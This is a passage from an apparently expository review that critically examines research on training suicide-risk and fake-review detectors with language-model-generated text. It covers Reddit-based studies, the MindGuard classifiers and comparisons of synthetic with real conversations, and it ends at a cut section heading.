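Sellers can now have a language model write their fake reviews, and a developer can stage training examples with the same model. These examples will be much closer to the text the detector has to find than crowdworkers' imitations were. But the seller may use a different model. *A General Method for Detecting Information Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) tests a detector on reviews from Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which generated none of the detector's training data. The researchers consider their method particularly useful for new models of this kind.

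Detection without training appears to be much harder. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) showed 50 product reviews to people and to seven language models, asked which ones a model had written, and concluded that neither group could tell. The models received only an instruction and the review with its product information, with no labelled examples, so the result doesn't rule out a trained detector.

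A model's account of despair only imitates what a person in crisis would write, whereas a model's review becomes a genuine example of a fake review if a seller posts it unchanged.

### Lying reviewers and people in distress

People who write fake reviews for a living try to pass as ordinary customers, and they can change their style when a site starts removing their reviews. Some suicidal people also hide how they feel, but most have no reason to study a detector and write to evade it. If skilful disguise caused part of the drop on Yelp, that part should be smaller for distress.

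On the other hand, a crowdworker is more like a commercial faker than a role-player is like a suicidal person. The crowdworker and the faker both invent opinions for money, often about a hotel they haven't stayed in or a book they haven't read. Their reviews were still easy to tell apart, so role-played distress could well differ even more from genuine distress.

The most important difference is probably the subject matter. Fake and honest reviews praise the same hotels, so a detector can only tell them apart by style, and the crowdworkers got the style wrong. Crisis messages often differ from ordinary ones in subject, so a simulation that gets the style wrong may still be good enough. In harder cases, where a person in crisis never mentions death or the detector has to distinguish a suicidal user from a novelist or a worried friend, the subject no longer separates crisis messages from others,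 so the simulation has to reproduce how people in distress write.

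## Suicidal posts written by language models, tested on Reddit

In *Socially Aware Synthetic Data Generation for Suicidal Ideation Detection*, Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2024) trained detectors on suicidal posts written by language models. They tested these detectors on posts by real Reddit users and compared them with a baseline trained on real posts.

### How they generated the posts

Ghanadian and colleagues searched psychology and medical databases for research on suicidal thoughts and picked out 14 recurring themes, including states of mind such as depression, hopelessness, anger and perfectionism, and circumstances such as unemployment, bullying, bereavement, immigration and racism. They listed the themes in a prompt and had a language model write suicidal and non-suicidal texts on each one. In the prompt, they defined a suicidal text as one that would lead a reader to think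 the writer was likely to attempt suicide soon, and a non-suicidal text as one that gave no evidence of risk.

Three models wrote the posts: OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Google's Flan-T5-XXL and the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. All three are far weaker than current models, so the results show what was possible in 2024. Each model also wrote a set without the list of topics, and GPT-3.5 wrote another after seeing eight real examples from the Reddit training data. These sets each had between 395 and 646 texts. A further set combined 1,352 topic-based texts from all three models. Ghanadian and colleagues also tried generating posts at four levels of risk, but detectors trained on those were right at most 41% of the time.

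In GPT-3.5's suicidal text about bullying, the writer hides the torment from their parents and thinks about "ending it all". In the non-suicidal text, the writer joins a support group, starts exercising and is now confident and proud.

The detectors were ALBERT and DistilBERT, two small language models that Ghanadian and colleagues trained further on each set of posts.

### The Reddit users and their labels

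The real posts came from the University of Maryland Reddit Suicidality Dataset, which grew out of the study by Shing and colleagues. Raters had read each user's posts and rated the user's risk as none, low, moderate or high. Ghanadian and colleagues counted moderate and high risk as suicidal and the rest as non-suicidal. They used 561 users for training and 172 for testing. In the test set, 110 users were labelled suicidal and 62 non-suicidal.

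The paper doesn't say who the raters were, but crowdworkers probably supplied most of the 733 ratings, because Shing and colleagues' specialists read the posts of only 245 users.

It is also unclear who the non-suicidal users were. *Suicide Ideation Detection from Social Media Using Language Models* (Ghanadian, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes this study, describes 496 rated users who had posted on the SuicideWatch forum and 497 control users who had not. Since the experiment had 733 users, more than the 496 who were rated, some were presumably controls. If so, the test was easier than it sounds, because telling a suicidal person from an ordinary Reddit user is easier than telling them from a distressed person at low risk.

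### What the detectors achieved

Ghanadian and colleagues mainly report F1, which combines recall and precision:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 doesn't count the non-suicidal users a detector correctly leaves unflagged, so it can make a detector look better than it is when most of the test cases are suicidal. A program that flagged all 172 users would have an F1 of 0.78, even though only 64% of its answers would be right.

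When trained on real posts, the DistilBERT detector had an F1 of 0.75 and the ALBERT detector 0.87. Both had an F1 of 0.82 when trained on the mixed generated set. The table gives the results for ALBERT. Its last two columns were calculated from the published accuracy and F1, and are rounded to the nearest five points because those scores have only two decimal places.

| Training text | Accuracy | F1 | Suicidal users flagged | Other users flagged |
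|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real Reddit posts | 0.87 | 0.87 | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-3.5, no topics | 0.70 | 0.79 | 90% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5, topics | 0.71 | 0.79 | 85% | 55% |
| GPT-3.5, topics and real examples | 0.67 | 0.66 | 50% | 5% |
| Flan-T5, no topics | 0.48 | 0.54 | 50% | 50% |
| Flan-T5, topics | 0.62 | 0.64 | 55% | 20% |
| Llama 2, no topics | 0.33 | 0.49 | 50% | Nearly all |
| Llama 2, topics | 0.75 | 0.78 | 70% | 15% |
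| All three models, topics | 0.77 | 0.82 | 80% | 30% |

The detector trained on the mixed set clearly learned something that applies to real people. It flagged about four in five suicidal users, but also nearly a third of the others. Many detectors trained on a single model's posts did much worse. The one trained on Llama 2's posts without topics was worse than guessing, since it flagged nearly all the non-suicidal users but only half the suicidal ones.

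Ghanadian and colleagues conclude that the list of topics greatly improves the generated data. It did for Flan-T5 and Llama 2, but for GPT-3.5 it raised accuracy by only one point and left F1 unchanged. The list may therefore have helped mainly by keeping the weaker generators on task.

### Two kinds of F1

The F1 of 0.87 for the ALBERT model trained on real data can't be the same measure as the other F1 scores in the table. At 87% accuracy, the model made about 23 mistakes, so its F1 for the suicidal group must be between 0.88, if every mistake was a missed suicidal user, and 0.91, if every mistake was a false alarm.

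Ghanadian and colleagues probably averaged the F1 over the risk groups for this detector. In the thesis, Ghanadian reports that its accuracy and recall are both 0.865. The two are always equal when recall is averaged in proportion to group size. The scores for the generated sets can't be averages of this kind, because such an average could not reach 0.82 at an accuracy of 0.77.

The same scores for training on real data also appear in the results for the harder task of telling all four risk levels apart, so the researchers may have copied them from there. If so, the baseline may be even better than reported, since merging four levels into two removes some mistakes and adds none.

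ALBERT scored six to nine points lower on F1, and ten points lower on accuracy, when trained on generated posts instead of real ones. For DistilBERT, the published F1 scores suggest that generated posts were better (0.82 against 0.75), but the accuracies were almost identical (0.76 against 0.77).

### Adding real posts

Ghanadian and colleagues then added real posts to GPT-3.5's topic-based set and trained ALBERT on the combination. With 10% of the real training data, its F1 was 0.79, the same as with none. It rose to 0.84 with 20% and 0.88 with 30%. They present 0.88 as better than the 0.87 from the full set of real posts. Accuracy is the fairer comparison, and it was lower with the combination, at 0.83 against 0.87.

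They also did not train a detector on the 30% of real posts alone. Those posts, from about 170 users, might account for most of the improvement. Without this comparison, we can't tell whether the generated posts helped.

*Improving Suicidal Ideation Detection in Social Media Posts* (Ghanadian, 2025) is a follow-up with the same gap. It added five topics to the prompt, including dementia, chronic pain and stigma against sexual minorities, and generated more posts with GPT-3.5. Training on these posts plus 30% of the real ones gave an F1 of 0.91 on Reddit users, compared with 0.87 for the full real set. Accuracy rose only from 0.87 to 0.88, a difference of two or three people if the test set again had 172. The generated posts could still save a lot of annotation, unless the 30% of real posts would have done as well alone. ALBERT trained only on the generated posts had an F1 of 0.81 and an accuracy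 of 0.72.

### When a real-trained detector reads generated posts

Ghanadian also tested the detectors on generated posts. The detector trained on real posts labelled only 67% of the generated posts correctly, with an F1 of 0.70. Training on the combined set raised F1 to 0.90.

Ghanadian's explanation is that the generated posts cover topics that are rare or missing in the real training data. That may be part of it, but other reasons are possible. The generated non-suicidal posts often describe serious suffering followed by a recovery, as in the bullying example, and a detector that has learned to react to distress might flag them despite the happy ending. The test set also included posts generated by Flan-T5 and Llama 2 without topics, which had proved very poor training material. Some labels may also be wrong, since they came from the generating models and the two annotators who checked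 them had backgrounds in computer science rather than clinical training. The annotators kept 89% of the labels.

Any of these could lower the score even if the detector recognised every real suicidal person who wrote about racism or immigration. The score of 0.70 shows that the generated posts differ from the real ones in ways that affect a detector, but it doesn't show whether the real posts are missing something important.

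The rise to 0.90 is unsurprising, since the added posts came from one of the models that wrote the test. It shows that the detector learned how these models write about suicide, which helps find people in distress only to the extent that people write the same way.

### Topics that Reddit users seldom mention

Generated posts could still be valuable if they covered experiences missing from real training data. A detector trained on few posts in which suicidal people write about racism might miss those who do, and they may already get less help. Developers can't easily collect more posts on a subject people avoid, but they can generate as many as they need with a language model.

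To find out what was missing, Ghanadian reviewed 51 psychology papers, listed 23 risk factors and used a program to look for them in three collections of Reddit posts. The program found no posts about anger, perfectionism, bereavement, immigration, dementia, schizophrenia or stigma against sexual minorities. It found racism in only one collection, in 36 of about 2,050 posts, compared with 806 about depression. The generated posts covered the topics much more evenly.

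Some people in these collections were very likely angry or grieving, but the program may have missed them. It compared each post with a few seed words per topic and labelled it with the closest topic. The seeds for anger were "outrage" and "annoyed", and the only one for dementia was "Alzheimer". If a widow wrote mainly about feeling depressed, the program would probably label her post as depression. The generated posts were easier to sort because the model had been told to write about a particular topic.

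Ghanadian suggests that Reddit users describe depression and anxiety rather than the underlying causes. If so, generated posts that name the cause may not help much. Someone worn down by racism might write only about being exhausted, and a detector needs to recognise that message. But people may be more open about the cause in a private conversation with a chatbot, and training on posts that mention it would be more useful there. Testing this would require genuine posts by suicidal people on the missing topics, and Ghanadian tested those topics only on generated text.

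### Inside the classifier

In the thesis, Ghanadian examined whether the added posts changed how ALBERT represents these topics internally. Ghanadian trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate patterns, ideally one for each idea. It turned the 768 numbers ALBERT produces for each word or word fragment into 4,096 patterns. Ghanadian then measured the distance between the average pattern for generated posts on a topic and the average for ordinary Reddit posts.

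The distance was larger for most topics when ALBERT had trained on the combined set than when it had trained on real posts alone. On a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated directions, it grew by 0.33 for relationship problems, 0.31 for financial crisis and 0.27 for family issues. It shrank slightly for hopelessness and by 0.08 for unemployment, which was already very distinct. Ghanadian concludes that the classifier had formed clearer representations of the risk factors.

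The posts on each topic were generated and the ordinary posts were real, so the comparison can't separate the effect of topic from that of source. A classifier that had only become better at detecting GPT-3.5's style could show the same increase. Comparing generated posts on a topic with generated posts on harmless subjects would remove that problem. Ghanadian also did not test whether changing these patterns alters the classifier's decisions, and lists this as future work.

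### Do language models repeat themselves?

Generated posts may cover more topics but express them in fewer ways. Ghanadian concludes that their vocabulary is significantly less diverse than that of real posts, based on entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. However, average entropy was similar, at 4.27 for generated posts and between 4.17 and 4.31 for the three Reddit collections. The main difference was that entropy varied much less among the generated posts.

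These values are also too low to be based on word counts. A 75-word post, about the length of a published sample, would score around 5 or more if it used as many different words as the generated posts did on average. A value near 4.3 is typical of letter counts, which are a poor measure of vocabulary. Generated posts were more varied than those in the Maryland set by another measure, the share of different words within a text (73% against 61%). But Ghanadian had joined each Maryland user's posts into one text, and this share falls as a text gets longer.

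The published samples suggest that the same phrases recur from post to post, which neither measure can show. Of four suicidal texts by GPT-3.5, three use the word "burden", and two of those contain the phrase "a burden on everyone around me". The Los Angeles volunteers also called themselves a burden more often than the men who had died did. Four samples are very little evidence, but a developer could easily check a whole training set for repeated phrases.

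Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, counted repetition in a related area. They needed pairs of abusive and neutral sentences to train a program to rewrite abusive messages politely, and they had five language models, altered so that they would not refuse, write the abusive half. The human-written data contained 390 different insults, while the generated sets contained between 293 and 386. One model used its most common swear word 15,413 times, compared with 6,080 for the most common one in the human data.

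A program trained on human pairs scored 0.481 on a measure combining politeness, preserved meaning and fluency. Programs trained on the generated pairs scored 0.02 to 0.05 lower when the models had rewritten neutral messages from the same collection as the human data, and 0.12 to 0.16 lower when they had rewritten negative film reviews.

Pletenev and colleagues blame the narrower range of insults, but their figures only weakly support that. Training on the generated set with 386 different insults, almost as many as in the human data, led to a score of 0.338, while a set with only 310 led to 0.459, the best score for any generated set. The source of the sentences mattered much more than the number of insults. Heavy repetition of a few words may still do harm, since a count of different insults doesn't measure it. The study trained a rewriting program, and repetitive examples may be less of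 a problem for a detector, which only has to recognise abuse.

### Is suicide risk too subjective to simulate?

Language models may also be worse at simulating some kinds of text than others. In *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write training texts for ten tasks, then compared classifiers trained on those texts with classifiers trained on real text. They also asked crowdworkers which tasks were more subjective. The classifiers trained on synthetic text did slightly worse on objective tasks and much worse on subjective ones. The table shows F1 scores, averaged over the classes, for BERT, which belongs to the same family as ALBERT.

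| Task | Trained on real text | Trained on generated text | Generated from real examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 95.3% | 89.3% | 91.5% |
| Spam messages | 97.2% | 93.8% | 94.3% |
| Sarcastic headlines | 89.9% | 51.1% | 63.6% |
| Humour | 97.0% | 56.0% | 86.9% |

Some of the largest losses may reflect quirks of the real collections. Crowdworkers' agreement on which texts were humorous was only 0.06, barely above chance, yet the classifier trained on real text reached 97%. It probably relied on a difference other than humour between the two classes in that collection, which GPT-3.5 would not be expected to reproduce.

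Crowdworkers agree fairly well on suicide risk, even though it sounds like a subjective judgement. Their agreement was 0.55 in Shing and colleagues' study, slightly above the 0.51 that Li and colleagues found for news topics, the highest agreement among their ten tasks. The comparison is loose because risk levels form a scale and news topics do not. Still, ALBERT lost ten points of accuracy on the Maryland test, which is closer to the six points lost on news topics than to the 35 lost on humour.

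Even within a task, classifiers trained on generated text usually did better on texts whose label people agreed on. A detector trained on generated posts may therefore handle an open statement of intent well but have more trouble with an ambiguous message.

Real examples helped in nearly all of Li and colleagues' tests, but in Ghanadian and colleagues' study they lowered F1 from 0.79 to 0.66. The flag rates suggest this drop is less serious than it looks, because with real examples the detector caught far fewer suicidal users but flagged almost nobody else. A lower threshold might have restored much of its recall, but Ghanadian and colleagues did not report results at other thresholds.

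### Do labelled Reddit posts count as real distress?

The Reddit users wrote their posts without a researcher's instructions, so the posts are much closer to genuine crisis text than anything a role-player or language model produces. The labels are weaker evidence because they record only readers' judgments of the posts.

If a suicidal user hid their distress from the raters, the dataset labels them non-suicidal, and a detector that misses them is scored as correct. The scores therefore measure how well a detector finds people whose distress is visible to a reader.

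The test labels may also favour the generated posts as training data. Ghanadian and colleagues took the definitions of risk in their prompt from the instructions given to the Maryland raters. GPT-3.5 was in effect writing posts to match the raters' idea of a suicidal person, and the test measured agreement with those raters. A detector trained this way might do worse if tested against clinicians' assessments or later suicide attempts.

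All the genuine text in Ghanadian's studies came from Reddit, and Ghanadian warns that the detectors may work less well on other platforms. A crisis line would be a demanding test because people there often write a line or two at a time, and what they reveal depends partly on what the counsellor asks.

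## Crisis conversations generated by two language models

Each of Ghanadian's generated posts stood alone, but a person talking to a chatbot may mention suicide only after ten messages about work. To get training data for such conversations, a developer can have one language model play a patient and another the therapist. The digital health company Sword Health did this for MindGuard, a pair of detectors with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters that it released in February 2026.

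### How MindGuard learned what a crisis looks like

Farinhas and colleagues, who built MindGuard, wrote roughly 300 scenarios with help from clinicians. Each one describes the patient's symptoms, mood and way of talking, and how the risk should develop over the conversation. In one, the patient begins with lonely small talk, wonders around the sixth message whether anyone would notice if they disappeared, and in the eighth admits to wanting to die. In a harmless scenario, the patient is thinking about changing career after ten years.

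Z.ai's model GLM-4.6 played every patient. The therapist was one of two models with extra training for mental health conversations, and it saw only what the patient wrote. GLM-4.6 then labelled each of the patient's messages as safe, a self-harm risk or a risk of harm to others. It labelled each conversation five times, and the majority label for each message was kept. Of the 5,812 labelled messages, 62.1% were safe, 21.3% showed a self-harm risk and 16.5% showed a risk of harm to others.

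The safe messages include symptoms of depression, past trauma and figures of speech such as "drowning in work", because therapists routinely hear these and a detector that reacted to each of them would be useless. Farinhas and colleagues used the labelled messages to retrain Qwen3Guard-Gen, an existing family of general safety classifiers.

Using GLM-4.6 as both patient and labeller is convenient but risky. If the model associates suicidal distress with one way of talking, it will write patients who talk that way and then easily detect their distress when labelling. Quieter despair would be missing from the conversations, and if it did appear, GLM-4.6 might label it safe. Farinhas and colleagues report no check of these labels against clinicians' judgement.

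The labeller also read all the patient's messages together, including later ones, whereas MindGuard has to judge each message from the conversation so far. Farinhas and colleagues chose this approach to get better labels. Training on these labels could teach the detector to pick up early signs, but it could also teach it to flag remarks that look worrying only to someone who knows how the conversation ends.

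### Psychologists as patients

For the test, ten licensed psychologists played patients in chats with a therapist model. They played seven types of patient, such as a single mother or a person whose children have left home, and produced both low-risk and high-risk conversations for each. Each chat was supposed to last 25 minutes and include at least ten patient messages. A language model had written the patients' life stories, so the psychologists' chats were also partly based on synthetic text.

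Three other psychologists labelled each message in 67 of these conversations without seeing the therapist model's reply to it. By majority vote, they judged 42 of the 1,134 messages (3.7%) unsafe, 20 for self-harm and 22 for harm to others. These 42 messages came from only 17 conversations.

The three psychologists agreed unanimously on 94.4% of the messages, but most of the messages were plainly safe. They disagreed on about 64, more than the 42 that were unsafe. Their agreement after correction for chance was 0.57. Together, these figures imply that they were unanimous on only about two dozen of the unsafe messages. Farinhas and colleagues attribute the 0.57 to the rarity of unsafe messages, but it also means that trained psychologists differed on many of the cases a detector had to find.

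The experiment by Farinhas and colleagues measures transfer from synthetic text to role-played text, and nobody in it was in crisis. Their paper and Sword Health's announcement of the work both state clearly that psychologists simulated the patients. Some of the wording could still suggest a test on real users, since the paper refers to "human participants" and the announcement says the test set evaluates classifiers under "realistic conditions". The test is harder than one on more GLM-4.6 conversations, because people wrote the messages and other people labelled them. But clinicians helped write the training scenarios, psychologists played the test patients, and other psychologists supplied the labels, so a misconception common among clinicians could affect all three without lowering the score.

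### The results on 42 unsafe messages

Farinhas and colleagues compared MindGuard with several general safety classifiers, counting both kinds of risk together as unsafe.

| Detector | AUROC | False positive rate at 90% recall | False positive rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindGuard 8B | 0.982 | 3.1% | 5.4% |
| MindGuard 4B | 0.981 | 4.1% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 0.970 | 6.6% | 8.8% |
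| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B (OpenAI) | 0.960 | 8.4% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, strict setting | 0.953 | 15.0% | 25.7% |

At 90% recall, the larger MindGuard model catches about 38 of the 42 unsafe messages and wrongly flags about 34 of the 1,092 safe ones. About 53% of its flags are therefore right, compared with about 35% for Llama Guard 3 8B. The experimenters decided how many high-risk conversations to include, so neither percentage can be expected to hold in a real service. If one message in 200 were unsafe, only 13% of the MindGuard model's flags would be right.

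Farinhas and colleagues used the test labels to choose a threshold that gives 90% recall, so the 90% is not a result. Somebody running the detector on new conversations would have to choose a threshold without labels. If a detector catches 38 of 42 messages, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere between 78% and 96%. Even that range is too narrow, because the calculation assumes the messages are independent, but they came from 17 conversations by at most ten people.

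The false positive rates are fragile for the same reason. Catching 38 of the 42 unsafe messages means missing the four with the lowest scores, so the threshold depends on the score of a single message, the fifth lowest. Lowering the threshold to catch two more adds about 25 false alarms for MindGuard 8B. Its AUROC is 0.012 higher than Llama Guard 3 8B's, a lead smaller than the standard error of its own score (roughly 0.015). Because both models were tested on the same messages, the comparison is somewhat more precise than this standard error suggests, but not enough to be confident that MindGuard would still lead on another 67 conversations.

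Llama Guard may also have had worse instructions. Its instructions from Farinhas and colleagues listed feeling worthless, losing interest in things and getting dramatically worse in mood as signs of self-harm risk, but the psychologists were to label symptoms of depression as safe unless there were suicidal thoughts. Llama Guard's labels could therefore be scored as wrong even when they followed its instructions.

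The bottom row of the table is the most useful for judging the synthetic data because it shows the model that MindGuard 8B started from. Training on the generated conversations cut that model's false positive rate at 90% recall from 15.0% to 3.1%. The drop is probably too large to be an accident of the sample. Part of it must come from learning Sword Health's definition of risk, which the original model had never been given. The experiment can't show how much the model learned about people in distress, because it had no test text from real people and no baseline trained on real text.

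### Self-harm alone

MindGuard looks less impressive at detecting suicide risk alone than at detecting both kinds of risk. The next table shows each detector's results at its default threshold.

| Detector | Self-harm messages caught, of 20 | Harm-to-others messages caught, of 22 | Safe messages flagged, of 1,092 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindGuard 8B | 15 | 22 | 32 |
| MindGuard 4B | 14 | 22 | 40 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 15 | 15 | 17 |
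| Llama Guard 3 8B | 7 | 14 | 11 |

Sword Health's MindGuard 8B caught every threat to others but labelled a quarter of the self-harm messages safe. There were only 20 self-harm messages, so its true recall for self-harm could be anywhere from about 53% to 89%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard caught the same number of these messages and raised 12 false alarms about self-harm, compared with MindGuard's 13. At these settings, MindGuard's lead in accuracy therefore comes entirely from threats to others, although it is also 15 times smaller and so much cheaper to run on every message.

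At the threshold for 90% overall recall, MindGuard 8B finds about 16 of the 20 self-harm messages, or 80%, because going from 37 messages caught to 38 adds one self-harm message. To find 18, the threshold must be lowered to the one for 95% overall recall, where the model flags 5.4% of safe messages.

It isn't clear why threats were easier to detect. A threat usually names a target, and the taxonomy requires an identifiable one, which gives a detector something definite to look for. People hint at suicide more vaguely. The psychologists may also have played their angry patients more bluntly than their suicidal ones.

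Farinhas and colleagues also tried the detectors inside a working chatbot. A language model acted out 145 scripted crises, five times each, with a therapist model that received a warning whenever the detector flagged a message. With GLM-4.6 as the therapist, the chatbot carried on as normal instead of responding to the danger in 25.1% of conversations without a detector and 7.6% with MindGuard 4B. This shows that a flag can change what a chatbot does, but this part of the study involved no real patients or human actors. A language model wrote the crises, and GLM-4.6 judged the responses.

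### The company's later tests

MindGuard's developers have since helped test a safety classifier, probably MindGuard or a successor, on two public collections of text with human labels. Areias, Botelho and colleagues report the results in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*. They also added a second step, a "pass-gate", which checks whether a flagged message meets clinical criteria before the chatbot reacts.

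| Test text | Recall, classifier alone | False positive rate, classifier alone | Recall with pass-gate | False positive rate with pass-gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 88.8% | 10.0% | 87.7% | 1.6% |
| CRADLE Bench | 89.0% | 7.5% | 88.1% | 5.9% |

The gate removed most of the false alarms on Aegis 2.0 with almost no loss of recall. These are good scores on text that Sword Health did not create. However, we can't tell from the human labels whether people in distress wrote the text, and there is no baseline detector trained on real text for comparison.

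The same researchers ran the complete system on conversations with 200 synthetic patients, and recall was much lower. The system flagged only 57% of the messages that carried a risk and 56% of those about self-harm, with false positive rates of about 4% and 1% respectively. Many of these patients had difficult personalities, including 18 "deflectors" and 13 "minimizers", and only three were "ready clients".

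Missing a message is less serious than missing a patient, because the system may catch the patient's next message. The pass-gate is also supposed to ask for clarification when a remark is ambiguous, so some of the misses may have led to a sensible question. Even so, recall was roughly 90% with psychologists and 57% with evasive synthetic patients, so the result depends heavily on who designs the simulation. Synthetic text isn't always easy for a detector, and a developer could make a detector look good or bad by adjusting how open the simulated patients are.

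### A filter for the chatbot's side

The suicide-prevention filter from Mila and ROOST, an organisation that publishes open safety tools, also did worse on less direct cases. It missed 11% of the indirect cases written by hand, compared with about 1% of the synthetic examples if its recall there was about 0.99, like its F1. ROOST gives no false positive rate for the handwritten set, so a different threshold might have narrowed the gap.

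This filter has an advantage over MindGuard because it screens the chatbot's replies, which a language model also writes in real use. Its synthetic training text is therefore much closer to what it has to find than a synthetic patient is to a person. The remaining difference is that the model writes the training replies because a researcher asked for harmful examples, whereas with a real user it drifts into harmful replies over a long conversation. The filter would also have trouble with these later replies because it looks at one reply at a time, and a reply such as "you've clearly thought this through" can be harmless or harmful depending on what came before.

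ROOST acknowledges most of this. It released the filter as a beta, and its list of remaining work includes better use of context and support for longer conversations. Specialists and Canadian suicide helplines raised these problems while Mila was developing the filter. ROOST also plans versions that read what users write. Those versions would lose the advantage of having a language model on both sides of the comparison, and the 0.99 would be weak evidence of how well they might work.

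### Generated patients and counselling transcripts

How well a detector trained on synthetic patients works on real ones depends partly on how the two differ. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly while studying privacy. They took 240 profiles from a US health survey, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 play each person and GPT-5.4 play the chatbot, and compared the conversations with HOPE, a set of 212 counselling transcripts. A psychotherapist on the team helped write the instructions, which told Claude to write casually and briefly and to keep personal matters private.

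The table converts their main effect sizes into the probability that a randomly chosen generated conversation would score higher than a randomly chosen HOPE transcript, based only on what the patients said.

| Feature of the patient's language | Generated conversation scores higher |
|---|---|
| Hedging, such as "maybe" or "I guess" | 86% |
| Variety of words | 82% |
| Repetition from one message to the next | 80% |
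| Absolute words, such as "always" or "never" | 79% |
| Negative words, such as "hopeless" or "tired" | 76% |
| First-person pronouns | 37% |
| Swings in emotional intensity | 4% |

The most striking result, in the last row, is that HOPE patients' language moved between calm and agitated far more than Claude's did. This measurement alone would distinguish the two sources with an AUROC of 0.96. Wang and colleagues conclude that the synthetic patients stay emotionally level, while real people's emotions shift as they talk.

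The synthetic patients also said more about their symptoms, despite being instructed to be private. An observer model could estimate how depressed the patient was in 86% of generated conversations, compared with 27% of HOPE transcripts. The synthetic patients said less about ordinary facts of their lives. The observer could infer the patient's age in 47% of generated conversations and 88% of HOPE transcripts. Wang and colleagues think a model asked to play a distressed person puts the distress first, whereas real people reveal it gradually and mention their jobs and families along the way. If so, a detector trained on generated patients may come to rely on symptoms that a real user leaves out.

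But some of these differences probably come from format. HOPE, introduced in *Speaker and Time-aware Joint Contextual Learning for Dialogue-act Classification in Counselling Conversations* (Malhotra, Waheed and colleagues, 2021), consists of transcribed counselling videos from YouTube, so its patients were speaking, while Claude's were typing. Nearly a quarter of HOPE patients' speech is acknowledgements or plain yes and no answers. Wang and colleagues scored emotion by averaging over the words in each turn, and an average over one or two words varies much more than an average over twenty. This alone would make spoken conversation look more volatile. HOPE patients also speak about 30 times per session, compared with 12 messages in the generated chats, and longer texts show less variety of vocabulary.

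The mix of people also differs. Wang and colleagues chose two-thirds of their profiles for moderate or serious distress, while HOPE includes family and child therapy. The gap in talk about depression may exist partly because fewer HOPE patients were depressed. Part of the hedging may come from the instructions, which stated that Claude had not yet made sense of what was wrong.

A more basic doubt about HOPE is whether all its clients are real. Malhotra and colleagues note that counselling sessions are rarely public because they contain sensitive information. Videos that are public may well include demonstrations for trainee therapists in which someone acts the client. If many of them do, the comparison is partly between synthetic and role-played patients, as it was for MindGuard. Wang and colleagues call HOPE an imperfect reference and use it because they know of no better one that is openly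 available. Researchers studying Ash, the AI therapist, had transcripts from real users, but few teams have such transcripts.

### Generated bullies and teenage actors

*Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation more obviously. It compares 120 generated conversations about cyberbullying with ten "authentic" WhatsApp chats, but teenagers role-played those chats after researchers asked them to act as bully, victim or supporter in one of four situations. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Grok-2 each wrote 40 of the generated conversations, about the same situations.

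Because the situations and roles were held constant, format explains less here than it does for HOPE. In all three models' conversations, each role did about the right share of the talking, and bullies gave orders and made accusations more often than victims. But the models got the amount of each behaviour wrong, and in different directions. Grok's bullies swore more than four times as often as the teenage bullies, and Llama's swore about as often. GPT-4o's swore far less, probably because of its safety training.

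The models also made their characters too consistent. About 25% of the messages from teenagers playing the victim's supporters were apologies or defences, compared with between 71% and 99% for models in the same role. These teenagers also joked in 5% of their messages, which the models almost never did. Real friends get distracted and make jokes at bad moments, and the teenagers apparently did the same when playing friends.

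If synthetic suicidal patients talk only about suicide, a detector trained on them might misclassify someone who jokes about a television programme between two remarks about wanting to die. The disagreement between models is another reason to use more than one, whereas MindGuard used only one for its patients. Ghanadian's mixed set from three models was also the best generated set for training one of the detectors. But Kazemi and colleagues had only ten chats by teenagers for comparison, and nearly half of the messages in them came from a single situation, so the exact percentages could easily change with another group.

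Distorted conversations can still be useful for training. Kazemi's group had earlier found that bullying detectors trained on generated data could perform almost as well as those trained on authentic data. A detector only has to identify bullying, so it may not matter much that the participants in the training data play their roles too faithfully.

Human readers hardly noticed the distortions. Three annotators rated short excerpts without knowing their source, and gave Llama's conversations 4.36 out of 5 for realism, against 4.38 for the teenagers'. They found Grok's characters more plausible in their roles than the teenagers (4.71 against 4.51), presumably because Grok's bullies and victims matched their expectations. As with the suicide notes, readers' approval is weak evidence that a text resembles real ones.

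### Clinicians' ratings of simulated users

Clinicians were less impressed by the simulated users in VERA-MH, a public test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, 2026) reports on 90 conversations in which GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 3 played one of ten users. Clinicians gave the users an average of 3.4 out of 5 for realism as people with mental health problems, and 2.9 for how they communicated. Gemini 3 scored highest on communication (3.2) and Claude Opus 4.1 lowest (2.5). The clinicians' main complaint was that the users repeated themselves, which fits the repetition Wang and colleagues measured.

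The clinicians knew that every user was a language model, and they had no genuine conversations to rate for comparison. They might have given real people low ratings too, since distressed people also repeat themselves. Bentley adds that the team has since given the simulated users a memory of what they have said, which seems to help.

The models did not follow their instructions closely, which is a more serious problem for anyone generating training data. Each profile specified a level of suicide risk, and clinicians reading the conversation chose the same level 72% of the time. In 53 of the 59 disagreements, they saw less risk than the profile specified. A developer who used the specified levels as labels would therefore train a detector to find risk that clinicians can't see in the text.

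The profiles also specified whether the user should be open or guarded about suicidal thoughts. Clinicians chose among three levels, and their ratings matched the instruction only 36.5% of the time. Given how often they used each level, ratings unrelated to the instructions would have matched between 27% and 45% of the time, so telling a model to be guarded had little visible effect. This matters because a detector is most likely to miss guarded users, so they are the ones developers most need to be able to generate on request. MindGuard's labels were based on the finished messages, so a patient who strayed from the scenario would not automatically be mislabelled, but Farinhas and colleagues may have got fewer guarded patients than they had planned.

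## General safety classifiers trained on red-team and synthetic text

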